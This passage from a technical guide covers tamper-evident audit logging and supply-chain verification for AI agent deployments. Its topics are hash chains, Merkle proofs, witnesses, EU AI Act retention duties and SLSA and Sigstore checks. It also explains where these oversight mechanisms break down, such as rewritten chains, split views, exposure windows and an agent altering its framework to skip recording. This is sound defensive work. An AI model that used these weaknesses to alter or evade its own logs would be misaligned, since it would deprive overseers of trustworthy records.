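- It prevents changes to false entries as firmly as to true ones.
- It depends on the storage provider, and closing the whole account may destroy what no single command could.
- It can't make an exception for a customer's address that should never have been in the log, which is another reason to store content separately.

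An outside auditor also has to take the company's word that the lock was on the whole time, unless the log is tamper-evident and the auditor can check it independently.

Sharif's format allows a tombstone, a record that replaces a deleted one so that the deletion stays visible. Tombstones conflict with strict locks because replacing the original record means overwriting it. A company that uses both would have to add the tombstone as a new entry and leave the original in storage until its lock expires.

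### Finding entries that are missing

Protecting stored entries establishes a log's integrity but not its completeness. If the gateway crashes after forwarding a request but before recording it, the log will have no entry for that request, even though all its existing entries are genuine.

Sequence numbers reveal many missing log entries. The gateway numbers the requests to each service consecutively, so if the log contains 88213 and 88215 but not 88214, an entry is missing. The gateway has to assign the number before any step that could lose the entry, because a request that never received a number leaves no gap.

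Entry numbers alone can't show that the end of the log is missing. If the latest entry is 88215, either nothing has happened since or the recorder has failed. The gateway distinguishes the two by writing a heartbeat entry every 30 seconds, even when no agent is active, with the time and the last number it assigned. If the heartbeats stop, recording has failed. If a heartbeat gives 88220 as the last number but the log ends at 88215, five entries are missing.

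Neither method detects a request that the gateway never handled. To find such requests, the company has to compare the gateway's records with those of the receiving services.

Suppose the gateway forwards 1,000 requests, numbered 88001 to 89000, to the ticket tool server in one day, and the tool server records 997. Comparing the two lists shows which request numbers are missing from the tool server's records.

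| Missing request | Gateway's record | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 88340 | Timeout, no reply | The ticket system has no such comment, so the request probably never arrived |
| 88702 | Success | The ticket system has the comment, so the tool server acted without recording it |
| 89000 | Forwarded at 23:59:59.9 | The tool server recorded it just after midnight, under the next day's date |

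Only request 88702 is a logging failure. The investigator can reconstruct it from the gateway's entry and the comment, and then look for the fault in the tool server. To avoid false alarms like 89000, the comparison can run a few minutes after midnight and match request numbers regardless of date.

The comparison should match individual request numbers, not just totals. If the tool server had missed three requests but recorded three that never went through the gateway, both totals would still be 1,000. The three extra requests would be much more serious than the three missing ones, because they would mean that either something reached the tool server by another route or the gateway failed to record traffic.

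Even at a recording rate of 99.7%, the missing entries may not be a random sample. Sharif's format, for instance, requires validators to reject records larger than 256 KB. A recorder that dropped these records would lose the most unusual requests, so it should instead store a shortened entry with the original length and hash.

Reconciliation works only if the receiver keeps honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened. Work inside the sandbox has no receiver, so the company has no receiver's log to reconcile it with. The company can compare the framework's entries with the kernel's, but a single tool call may cause thousands of system calls, so the counts won't match one to one.

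### Whether to act when recording fails

An outage of the log store forces the same choice between failing closed and failing open as an outage of the gateway. Databases faced a similar problem long ago and adopted the write-ahead log, in which the database records a change before making it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws the comparison and proposes that every operation with a side effect must produce an auditable record. Applied to the gateway, the method has three steps:

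1. The gateway writes the request and its decision to the log and waits for confirmation.
2. It forwards the request.
3. It writes a second entry with the result.

If the first step fails, the gateway should refuse the request, because the agent can try again later but nobody can reliably reconstruct an unrecorded action. If a failure comes after the second step, the log contains a request without a result. A person or an automatic job then has to find out from the receiving service what happened. Repeating the request could post the comment twice, unless the service uses the request number to ignore duplicates.

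Waiting for the log store to confirm each entry slows every request, and if the gateway refuses unrecorded requests, a broken log store stops all the agents. The gateway can reduce both problems by writing entries to a queue on its own disk and copying them to the store later, but anyone who controls the gateway can alter the entries before they are copied. The company might accept the queue for reading tickets and require confirmation from the store for any request that changes data or leaves the company. Requests to read outside websites need confirmation too, because they can carry data out. When the queue is full, the gateway should refuse all requests.

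The framework can't reliably enforce recording before acting, because an agent that alters the framework could skip the recording. The gateway should therefore enforce this order by holding the agent's request until the log entry is safely stored.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for some AI systems. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which include certain uses listed in Annex III and safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk under Annex III, but one that only fixes bugs would normally fall outside both groups. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

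According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It must record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the results.

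Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

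A retention lock of 184 days would cover any six calendar months. None of the three provisions requires write-once storage, tamper evidence or a check for missing entries, so a company could comply with all three and still keep a log that its own administrators can rewrite.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties without changing the text of the three provisions. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. Older systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection.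 Under the Omnibus, the three provisions no longer apply directly to machinery.

Article 12 lists purposes for logging rather than fields to record, so how much detail it requires is open to argument. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The article's wording neither confirms nor excludes this reading. Recording who approved an agent's action, and what that person saw at the time, would be sensible either way.

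### Draft formats for agent records

Several people have proposed common formats in individual Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The IETF has endorsed none of these proposals.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, dated 7 September 2026, defines four kinds of record. Interaction records cover conversations with users, including approvals. Action records describe the agent's actions at the point where they took effect. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and authorization transition records show how permissions changed over time. For interaction records, the draft refers to *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a separate proposal for recording conversations with agents. The February version of that proposal expired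 on 29 August.

Sharif's draft is closer to a finished file format. The March 2026 version requires eleven fields in each record, including a hash that links it to the previous record. That version is less reliable on the law. It says the logging duty takes effect on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus has since changed. It also says Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognized standards, but that paragraph contains no such requirement.

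Neither draft's basic record contains everything an overseer needs:

| Field | Sharif, mandatory in a tool-call record | Kühlewind and Birkholz, sample action record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Agent identity | Yes, with version | Yes |
| User identity | No | Yes |
| Tool | Yes | Target service and operation |
| Arguments | Hash only | No |
| Policy version | No | No, but the permissions in force and their expiry |
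| Decision and result | One outcome field, such as "success" or "denied" | No |

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their samples as placeholders, so the omissions may be temporary. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session to discuss forming a working group on the subject, and the request was still at the "Proposed" stage on 28 May. A company that deploys agents before a standard exists can define its own fields and use the drafts' names where they fit, to make later conversion easier.

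## Making any change to the log detectable

With write-once storage alone, an outside auditor still has to trust the company's claim that the log is unchanged. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor check this independently. The log store computes hashes over the entries as they arrive, and anyone who has kept one of these hashes can later check whether the entries it covers have changed.

### The hash chain

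In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. Write e(i) for the text of entry i, H for a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The chain then follows one rule:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

The starting value h(0) is fixed, for example 32 zero bytes. Suppose the coding agent's log holds four entries:

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
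|---|---|---|
| 1 | `bugfix-3` read ticket 4812 | h(1) = H(h(0) ‖ e(1)) |
| 2 | `bugfix-3` posted comment 90377 on ticket 4812 | h(2) = H(h(1) ‖ e(2)) |
| 3 | `bugfix-3` downloaded a library from the mirror | h(3) = H(h(2) ‖ e(3)) |
| 4 | `bugfix-3` filed a bug report on GitHub | h(4) = H(h(3) ‖ e(4)) |

Later, an administrator edits entry 2 so that it names a different ticket. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the stored value for h(1) but a new value for h(2), because the text has changed. Each hash depends on the one before it, so h(3) and h(4) also change, even though entries 3 and 4 are the same. The first mismatch shows where the edit is. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

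Kodathala's gateway chains all its decisions this way. A built-in check reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry, or altered content.

An intact chain is evidence that the log's entries haven't been altered, but it doesn't prove that they are true or that the log is complete. If a compromised gateway records a refused request as allowed, the chain preserves the false entry. If a write fails before it reaches the log store, the next entry links to the last one that arrived, so the chain has no gap. *waxseal* (2026), an open-source Python library that keeps hash chains for agent frameworks, therefore reports the number of dropped writes separately from the result of the chain check. It also distinguishes a count of zero from a missing count. To find the missing entries, the company still needs the sequence numbers and comparisons described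 in the previous section.

### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

Two kinds of tampering leave a valid chain. An administrator with write access can edit entry 2 and then recompute h(2), h(3) and h(4), because the hash function is public and the chain contains no secret. The administrator could also delete entries 3 and 4, which would leave a shorter but still valid chain.

An auditor can detect a rewritten or shortened chain if someone outside the administrator's control has kept h(4) and the number 4. The value h(4) is a log head, a short value that commits to the whole log up to a given entry. A rewritten chain ends in a different value, and a shortened one has no fourth entry. With SHA-256, a head is only 32 bytes, however long the log is.

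Kodathala's gateway supplies the current head of its log on request so that operators can store it in a write-once bucket or a public transparency log. Kodathala acknowledges that without such an outside copy, nobody could detect that a privileged user had rewritten the whole table. *waxseal* suggests a timestamping service or a commit to a remote Git repository. The outside copy is useful only if the people who can rewrite the log can't also change the copy, so a Git commit adds no protection if the same administrator runs the Git server.

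Omega, the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), uses a trusted counter instead. It stores agents' long-term memory as a log on untrusted disks and stamps each entry with the value of a counter that can only go up. If someone replaces the log with an older copy, the stamps won't match the counter. This method needs no outside party to hold heads, but everyone who relies on the log has to trust the counter.

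### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key makes the chain harder to rewrite. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value computed from data and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one. But if the gateway always used the same key, an intruder who took over the gateway could read it and recompute the codes for the entire log.

In the late 1990s, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, and separately Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, proposed replacing the key after every entry. The version in *waxseal* works as follows:

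1. The operator generates a first key, A(1), and gives a copy to the auditor, who keeps it on another machine.
2. The recorder seals entry i by computing a MAC over the entry's hash with the current key, A(i).
3. It derives the next key by hashing the current one: A(i+1) = SHA-256(A(i)).
4. It erases A(i).

Suppose an intruder takes over the gateway just after entry 500. The intruder finds A(501) and can derive every later key, but can't recover A(500), because nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256. If the intruder edits entry 300, the hashes for entries 300 to 500 change and need new seals, which the intruder lacks the keys to make. The auditor can derive every key from A(1) and will find that the seal on entry 300 doesn't match. The intruder can still write anything from entry 501 on and seal it correctly.

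Evolving keys also help detect entries deleted from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes entries 451 to 500, the seals on the remaining entries are still valid, but the key file on the gateway has advanced to A(501), and the intruder can't turn it back to A(451). *waxseal* compares the key file with the length of the log. The intruder could destroy the key file, but its absence would be a reason to investigate.

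The protection depends on keys actually being erased. *waxseal* warns that Python programs can't reliably wipe a key from memory. If a nightly backup of the gateway includes the key file, anyone who obtains that backup can forge every seal made since that night. Coding mistakes can also undermine a sound scheme. *waxseal* includes checks added because of three vulnerabilities, published in 2023, in the sealing feature of journald, a widely used Linux logging service.

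This method protects the log from an intruder who arrives later, but not from a company that wants to falsify its own records, because an administrator who kept a copy of A(1) can recompute every seal. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use the term forward integrity for the older assumption that the machine keeping the log is honest until some moment and only the entries before that moment need protection. They instead assume that the log's operator is never trustworthy, which fits the case of a company whose agent has damaged a customer's data.

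The auditor who holds A(1) could also forge seals, so in a dispute neither the company nor the auditor could use the seals to prove its account. Signatures avoid this because only the signer has the private key. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter note that anyone can verify the signature-based schemes for audit logs, but that most require heavy computation by the machine writing the log and all require extremely heavy computation by whoever checks it. Their own scheme, LogFAS, verifies a batch of entries with one slow public-key operation for the whole batch and a fast hash calculation for each entry.

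### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to audit. To check one entry against a log head, an auditor needs everything between the two. In a log of 80 million entries, this averages 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB in Crosby and Wallach's calculation. Their solution is a form of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. For eight entries, the tree looks like this, with T(1–4) standing for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

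```
                        T(1–8)
                 /                  \
          T(1–4)                      T(5–8)
         /      \                    /      \
    T(1–2)      T(3–4)          T(5–6)      T(7–8)
    /    \      /    \          /    \      /    \
  T(1)  T(2)  T(3)  T(4)      T(5)  T(6)  T(7)  T(8)
```

The top hash, T(1–8), is the log head. If someone edits entry 3, then T(3), T(3–4), T(1–4) and T(1–8) all change.

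Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of website certificates. The logs let the owner of a domain notice a certificate that someone else obtained for it, but the specification says that the mechanism works for any kind of data. It defines two calculations:

- For a single entry, T(3) = H(0x00 ‖ e(3)).
- For a pair, T(3–4) = H(0x01 ‖ T(3) ‖ T(4)).

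The leading byte, 0 for entries and 1 for pairs, prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number, so seven entries split into four and three.

Suppose an auditor has the head T(1–8) and the company hands over entry 3. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company adds three hashes: T(4), T(1–2) and T(5–8). The auditor then makes four calculations:

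1. T(3) = H(0x00 ‖ e(3))
2. T(3–4) = H(0x01 ‖ T(3) ‖ T(4))
3. T(1–4) = H(0x01 ‖ T(1–2) ‖ T(3–4))
4. T(1–8) = H(0x01 ‖ T(1–4) ‖ T(5–8))

If the result equals the head, entry 3 was in the log when the company produced that head. This is an inclusion proof. The auditor doesn't have to see the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the auditor kept T(1–4) when the log had four entries and now receives T(1–8). The company sends a single hash, T(5–8). The auditor computes H(0x01 ‖ T(1–4) ‖ T(5–8)) and compares the result with the new head. If they match, the first four entries are the same in both logs, because any change to them would have changed T(1–4).

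The eight-entry case is convenient because four is a power of two. In Laurie and colleagues' example, proving that a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one takes four hashes. For a log of n entries, they give an upper limit of log₂(n), rounded up, plus one.

Proofs grow slowly because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. A million entries fit in a tree of 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

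### Measured costs

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on system logs from 13 of their department's servers. They collected four million events over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get a log of 80 million. The program used one core of a desktop processor:

| Operation | Speed | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry and sign the new head | 1,750 per second | – |
| Add an entry, with signing done on other hardware | 10,500 per second | – |
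| Produce an inclusion proof for one of the latest 5 million entries | 8,600 per second | 2,400 bytes on average |
| Produce an inclusion proof for an entry anywhere in the log | 32 per second | 3,100 bytes on average |
| Produce a consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 per second | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |

Signing took 83.3% of the time needed to add an entry, and hashing took much less. Crosby and Wallach estimate that signing only one head for every 16 entries would raise the speed to about 17,000 entries per second. Proofs for old entries were slow because the tree no longer fitted in memory, and the disk had to search for each piece. The tree took up 13.6 GB, nearly doubling the storage needed for the 14.0 GB of log text.

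These figures date from 2009, and the prototype used SHA-1 and 1024-bit signatures, which no longer count as secure. SHA-256 hashes are 12 bytes longer than SHA-1 hashes, but processors and disks have become much faster since then. Even on the 2009 prototype, agents that together produced 50 entries per second would have used less than 3% of its capacity, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. For agent gateways, Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, but this figure combines the policy check with database writes and doesn't show how long the chain takes by itself.

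### Proving that a search result is complete

An auditor investigating the coding agent may want to see only the requests that the gateway refused. Inclusion proofs would show that each entry the company supplied is genuine, but the company could leave out embarrassing entries.

Crosby and Wallach add flags to the tree so that an auditor can check that a list of refused requests is complete. The recorder flags each refused request, and every node above a flagged entry gets the flag too. The hashes cover the flags, so nobody can remove one later without changing the head. When the auditor requests the list, the log store opens every flagged branch down to its entries and supplies only the top hash of each unflagged branch. If every flagged branch is open, the auditor knows that the list includes every flagged entry.

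The same method can work with amounts, times or keywords, but the operator has to choose the attributes when setting up the log and can't add others later. The method also depends on the recorder setting the flags correctly.

### Signed heads and split views

A head is better evidence if the company signs it, together with the number of entries and the time, because the company can't later claim that the auditor made it up. If two signed heads for the same number of entries differ, they prove that the company, or someone with its key, produced two versions of the log.

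But the company could show different versions of the log to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the agent published a customer's address in a ticket comment, and both the customer and the company's insurer ask for access to the log. The company shows the customer the real log and shows the insurer a copy that omits the comment. It signs heads for both versions and extends both every day. Every inclusion and consistency proof that either reader checks is valid.

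The two specifications for certificate logs differ on how serious split views are. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) says that readers don't have to trust a log blindly, because the tree lets them detect split views by comparing heads and consistency proofs. Version 2.0 says that a misbehaving log can use split views to get around the specification's auditing mechanisms, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. It leaves countermeasures to other documents.

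If the customer has a head for 4,000 entries and the insurer has one for 5,000, they can ask the company for a consistency proof between the two. If their versions of the log diverged before entry 4,000, no valid proof exists. However, the customer and the insurer must know about each other and exchange heads, which neither specification provides for. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an entry to pass the resulting head to auditors immediately. They assume that at least one auditor is honest and that some auditor checks every head, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular head can safely tamper with the entries under it.

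### Independent witnesses

A private log for agents may have only two or three outside readers, who may never meet. Witnesses remove the need for them to find each other. A witness is an independent party that countersigns heads, and it follows a simple procedure:

1. It keeps the last head it signed for the log.
2. When the company submits a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old head to the new one.
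3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new head and keeps it in place of the old one. Otherwise it refuses and raises an alarm.

Readers accept a head only if it has enough witness signatures. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting versions of the log, because no consistency proof connects them. The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might collude with the company. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, the company can get two conflicting heads accepted only if at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses sign both.

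| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A single dishonest witness can therefore be enough to defeat a simple majority rule. Requiring four out of five witnesses is better for a company that can find five willing parties, such as its auditor, its insurer and a few large customers.

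Being a witness takes little effort. The witness stores one head per log and learns how many entries there are, but never sees the entries themselves. In describing these data structures, Google distinguishes checks that every client can make efficiently from a full audit, which requires downloading the entire dataset. It expects only a few dedicated auditors to perform full audits. Witnesses make the efficient checks, so someone else still has to read the entries to find out whether the agent did anything wrong.

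### The exposure window

Entries have this protection only after the company publishes a head that covers them. If the company's agents produce 50 entries per second and it publishes a head every 60 seconds, up to 50 × 60 = 3,000 entries are unprotected just before each publication. Anyone who controls the log store can alter those entries, recompute the hashes above them and publish a head that matches the altered version.

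| Time between heads | Entries without an outside commitment, at most | Heads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3,000 | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 8,640 |
| 1 second | 50 | 86,400 |

Delays in reaching the witnesses lengthen the window. If they take five seconds to respond, another 250 entries are at risk. The window also grows without limit if the company stops publishing heads, so witnesses should raise an alarm when one is late.

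The company can use a short interval for only the actions that need it. For example, before the gateway forwards a request to delete tickets, it could publish a head that covers the request's log entry and wait for the witnesses to sign. The entry for reading a ticket can wait for the next regular head. Evolving keys also help between heads, because an intruder who breaks in halfway through the minute can't secretly alter entries that the gateway has already sealed, but they don't help against an administrator who has the first key.

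Certificate logs handle the delay with receipts. When someone submits a certificate, the log immediately returns a signed promise to add it to the tree within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay (Laurie and colleagues specify this in the 2013 version). The company's log store could give similar receipts to services that send it entries. If an outside service holds a receipt and the log can't produce an inclusion proof after the deadline, the receipt is evidence that the log dropped the entry.

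### Looking after the keys

Anyone who steals the key that signs log heads can sign false ones. Witnesses limit the damage because they compare each new head with the last one they signed and would refuse a rewritten history even if it had a valid company signature. The thief could still add false entries to the end of the log. Keeping the key in protected hardware makes it harder to copy, but someone who controls the log store may still be able to get false heads signed.

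A more ordinary accident is losing the key, which leaves the company unable to sign new heads. An auditor who then receives heads signed with an unfamiliar key can't tell whether the company or an intruder replaced the old one. In a planned replacement, the company avoids this problem by recording the new public key as a log entry, using the old key to sign a head that covers that entry, and then switching. For emergencies, it should agree with the witnesses beforehand on how they will confirm a new key, preferably through a person they know.

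Unlike the signing key, the first key of an evolving chain should not stay on the gateway, and the auditor has to keep it for as long as anyone might want to check the log.

### False alarms after a format change

A routine software update can make an unaltered log look forged. Suppose the company adds a field for the policy version to its log records, and the new checking program includes that field when it recomputes the hashes of old records. Those records were originally hashed without the field, so they all fail the check.

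*waxseal* describes a production system whose entire history failed verification because the developers had widened the set of hashed fields without marking which records used which set. In August 2026, a tool that stores agents' memory was released with an unintended database change. When its developers went back to the earlier version, the program would not open the database because it didn't recognize the newer format. The only workaround turned off the safety check altogether. False alarms like these also make it easier to dismiss real ones.

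*waxseal* avoids the problem by hashing a small header with fixed fields. The header contains the hash of the record's content, so developers can change the content's format without affecting the chain. The header also contains a fingerprint of its own format, and the checking program verifies each record under the format it was written in. If the program doesn't recognize a record's format, it reports the record as unverifiable rather than altered.

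That distinction prevents false alarms after an update, but an operator should not ignore unverifiable records, since someone who alters a record might also alter its format label. The company should keep a list of every format it has used and investigate any record whose label isn't on the list. *waxseal* is a young project at version 0.1.1, and the evidence for its design is its developer's description. It is designed never to block the agent, so if a log write fails, the agent's action still goes ahead and the library counts a dropped write. It therefore can't replace a gateway that records requests before forwarding them.

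Small differences in formatting can cause false alarms as well. Two programs may write the same JSON record with its fields in different orders, which gives different hashes. Kodathala's gateway therefore converts each record to a standard form before hashing it.

### Erasing personal data by destroying its key

A log that reveals every deletion conflicts with a customer's right to have personal data erased. If the company removes the customer's address from an old entry, the hashes no longer match, and strict write-once storage wouldn't allow the removal anyway. Encryption offers a way around this:

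1. The company generates a separate encryption key for each customer and keeps it outside the log.
2. The recorder encrypts the customer's details with that key before it writes the entry.
3. The log's hashes cover the encrypted text.
4. When the customer asks for erasure, the company destroys the key.

The encrypted text stays in the log unchanged, so every hash, proof and old head is still valid, but nobody can read the details any more. This also works for copies that the company can't reach or overwrite, such as a locked archive. An entry that mentions two customers needs two separately encrypted parts, or erasing one customer's details would erase the other's.

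Erasing data by destroying its key fails if a forgotten backup of the key store survives or if a weakness is later found in the encryption. Destroying the key also has no effect on unencrypted copies in the ticket system or an investigator's notes. The ticket number and the time remain readable in the entry and may still identify the customer. Data protection law determines whether the remaining encrypted data counts as erased.

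Kodathala uses the term crypto-erasure for a method closer to the separate content storage described in the previous section. When a log row expires or a person asks for erasure, the gateway clears the row's encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid because the row hashes cover a digest of the content, not the encrypted text. The method doesn't require destroying a key, but it can't clear copies in write-once storage, and the remaining digest needs the same protection against guessing as any other hash of personal data.

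When entries pass their retention period, Crosby and Wallach use the flags in their tree to prove that the company deleted only what it was allowed to delete. In a test on the four-million-event log, they deleted 98.08% of the events, keeping only those from one server. The remaining tree was 2.29% of its original size, and they could still use it to prove that each deleted event had come from another server. Auditors have to finish any checks that rely on heads from the deleted stretch before the deletion, because the log can't produce proofs for those heads afterward.

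A company could also misuse erasure to hide what its agent did. Destroying a key should therefore require two people, neither of whom is responsible for the agent. The recorder should encrypt only personal details, leaving the tool, the decision and the result readable. The log should also record who destroyed the key, by name, and why, so that an investigator who finds unreadable content knows whom to ask.

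## Verifying the software, models and tools before they run

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the gateway writes, including false entries from a gateway that someone altered before the company installed it. Much of the code in the gateway, the credential broker and the log store comes from outside the company, so the company has to check these programs before they start, along with everything the agent runs or reads as instructions.

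### What a deployment consists of

| Component | Usual source | What the company can record at approval | Where it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images (the packaged files from which containers start) | The company's own builds, public registries | Hash of the image | When the cluster starts a pod |
| Packages | Public registries, through the mirror | Hash of each file | When the mirror accepts a package, and again at installation |
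| Model weights | The model's developer | Signed list of the hashes of all files | When the model server loads them |
| Prompts and gateway policies | The company's repository | Hash of the reviewed version | When the framework or gateway loads them |
| Tool servers and their descriptions | The company or an outside supplier | Hash of the image and of each description | When the pod starts, and when the gateway receives the descriptions |
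| Gateway, broker and log store | Often open-source projects | The same as for images and packages | In the build pipeline and the cluster, before they start |

Prompts and policies also need verification because changing one word in a policy can open a network route as easily as adding a new program can. The gateway needs a separate check because an altered gateway would approve its own code.

### Four checks and what each establishes

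The simplest check compares a component's hash with the one recorded at approval. For packages, the hashes go in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages need. Version numbers alone are not enough, and PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, warns in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the common command `pip freeze` records versions without hashes. A registry's users can move an image tag such as "3.4" to a different image, so a deployment should refer to an image by its hash, or digest, as Podala Narasimha does for the agent's sandbox.

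Unlike a matching hash, the publisher's signature helps the company decide whether to approve the next version, because it ties that version to the publisher's key. The signature doesn't help if someone has stolen the key or if the publisher unknowingly signs a bad build. In the SolarWinds attack, as SLSA summarizes it, the attacker compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behavior during each build. A signature on the output of such a build is still valid.

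Provenance is a signed statement of how, where and from what source code someone built an artifact. It can expose a file that didn't come from the usual build. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file where users downloaded the company's software. Provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected repository and build process.

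A reproducible build removes most of the need to trust a single build platform. If the developers eliminate variable details such as timestamps, anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Several independent parties can then build the software and compare hashes, and an attacker would have to compromise all of them to avoid a mismatch. The method is impractical for large models, since repeating the training would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights.

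| Check | What it establishes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | The file is the approved one, bit for bit | Malware that was in the approved version |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key or account signed the file | Malware signed with a stolen key or inserted during the build |
| Provenance | The stated builder made the file from the stated source | Malicious source code; a compromised build platform |
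| Reproducible build | The source code yields exactly this file | Malicious source code; a flaw in tools that all the builders use |

The later checks don't replace the hash, because every signature and provenance statement refers to an artifact by its hash.

### Levels of provenance

Provenance is only as reliable as the system that writes it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that grades this reliability. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November 2025. The levels for builds, from SLSA's *Build* track, are as follows:

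| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

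The signing key matters at L3 because a build runs a lot of code, including scripts from outside packages, and any script that could read the key could forge provenance for any file. Even L3 doesn't cover a malicious insider at the build platform, so the company has to decide which platforms to trust. SLSA recommends keeping the number small.

Build provenance also can't detect a malicious change in the official source code. SLSA cites an attack on the programming language PHP, in which someone broke into the project's code server and added two malicious changes. Even a perfect build of that code would have produced malicious software with accurate provenance. SLSA 1.2 therefore adds a Source Track, with levels for how a project reviews changes, keeps their history and enforces its rules. Tracks for dependencies and build environments are still in development.

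SLSA does not measure code quality or protect against a malicious publisher. An artifact's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a gateway at Build L3 can contain a library with no provenance.

The standard format for provenance comes from in-toto, a framework that began at New York University and reached the CNCF's highest maturity level in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025). In the current specification, version 1.1, a statement identifies an artifact, and a predicate attached to the statement contains a claim about the artifact, such as its provenance or test results. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement binds the claim to the artifact's digest, so nobody can attach a good test report to a different file. An envelope around the statement and predicate holds the signature, and a bundle groups several of these signed documents. The documents are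 called attestations, but they are separate from hardware attestation, which shows what a machine has loaded.

in-toto can also describe a whole sequence of steps. Clausner (2024) explains that a layout lists each step with its command, its materials (the files it starts from), its products and a signature. If the package that passed the tests has a different hash from the one that enters the release step, someone or something changed it in between.

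### Signatures without keys to look after

Publishers traditionally keep a signing key for years, and a thief can use a stolen copy until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free set of services and tools backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The signing program, usually Cosign, creates a fresh pair of keys in memory.
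2. It sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof of identity from a provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated build proves the identity of its workflow instead of a person's email address.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to that identity. Sigstore's *Fulcio* page gives its lifetime as 10 minutes.
4. Cosign signs the artifact and discards the private key.
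5. It records the artifact's digest, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log built on a Merkle tree like the one described in the previous section.

A verifier checking the signature months later also needs a trustworthy timestamp to know that it was made within those 10 minutes. Rekor used to supply the timestamp, but in the current version of the log, introduced in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the signing program gets it from a separate service. The new log adds entries in batches, so signing takes a few seconds longer. Sigstore also planned to have witnesses countersign the new log's heads. The old version still runs alongside it. Sigstore periodically replaces the log and moves it to a new address, so operators should not hard-code the address in their scripts.

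Anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore certificate. A verifier that checks only for a valid signature would therefore accept an attacker's package, signed under the attacker's own name. The verification policy has to specify which signer to accept, preferably one workflow in one repository.

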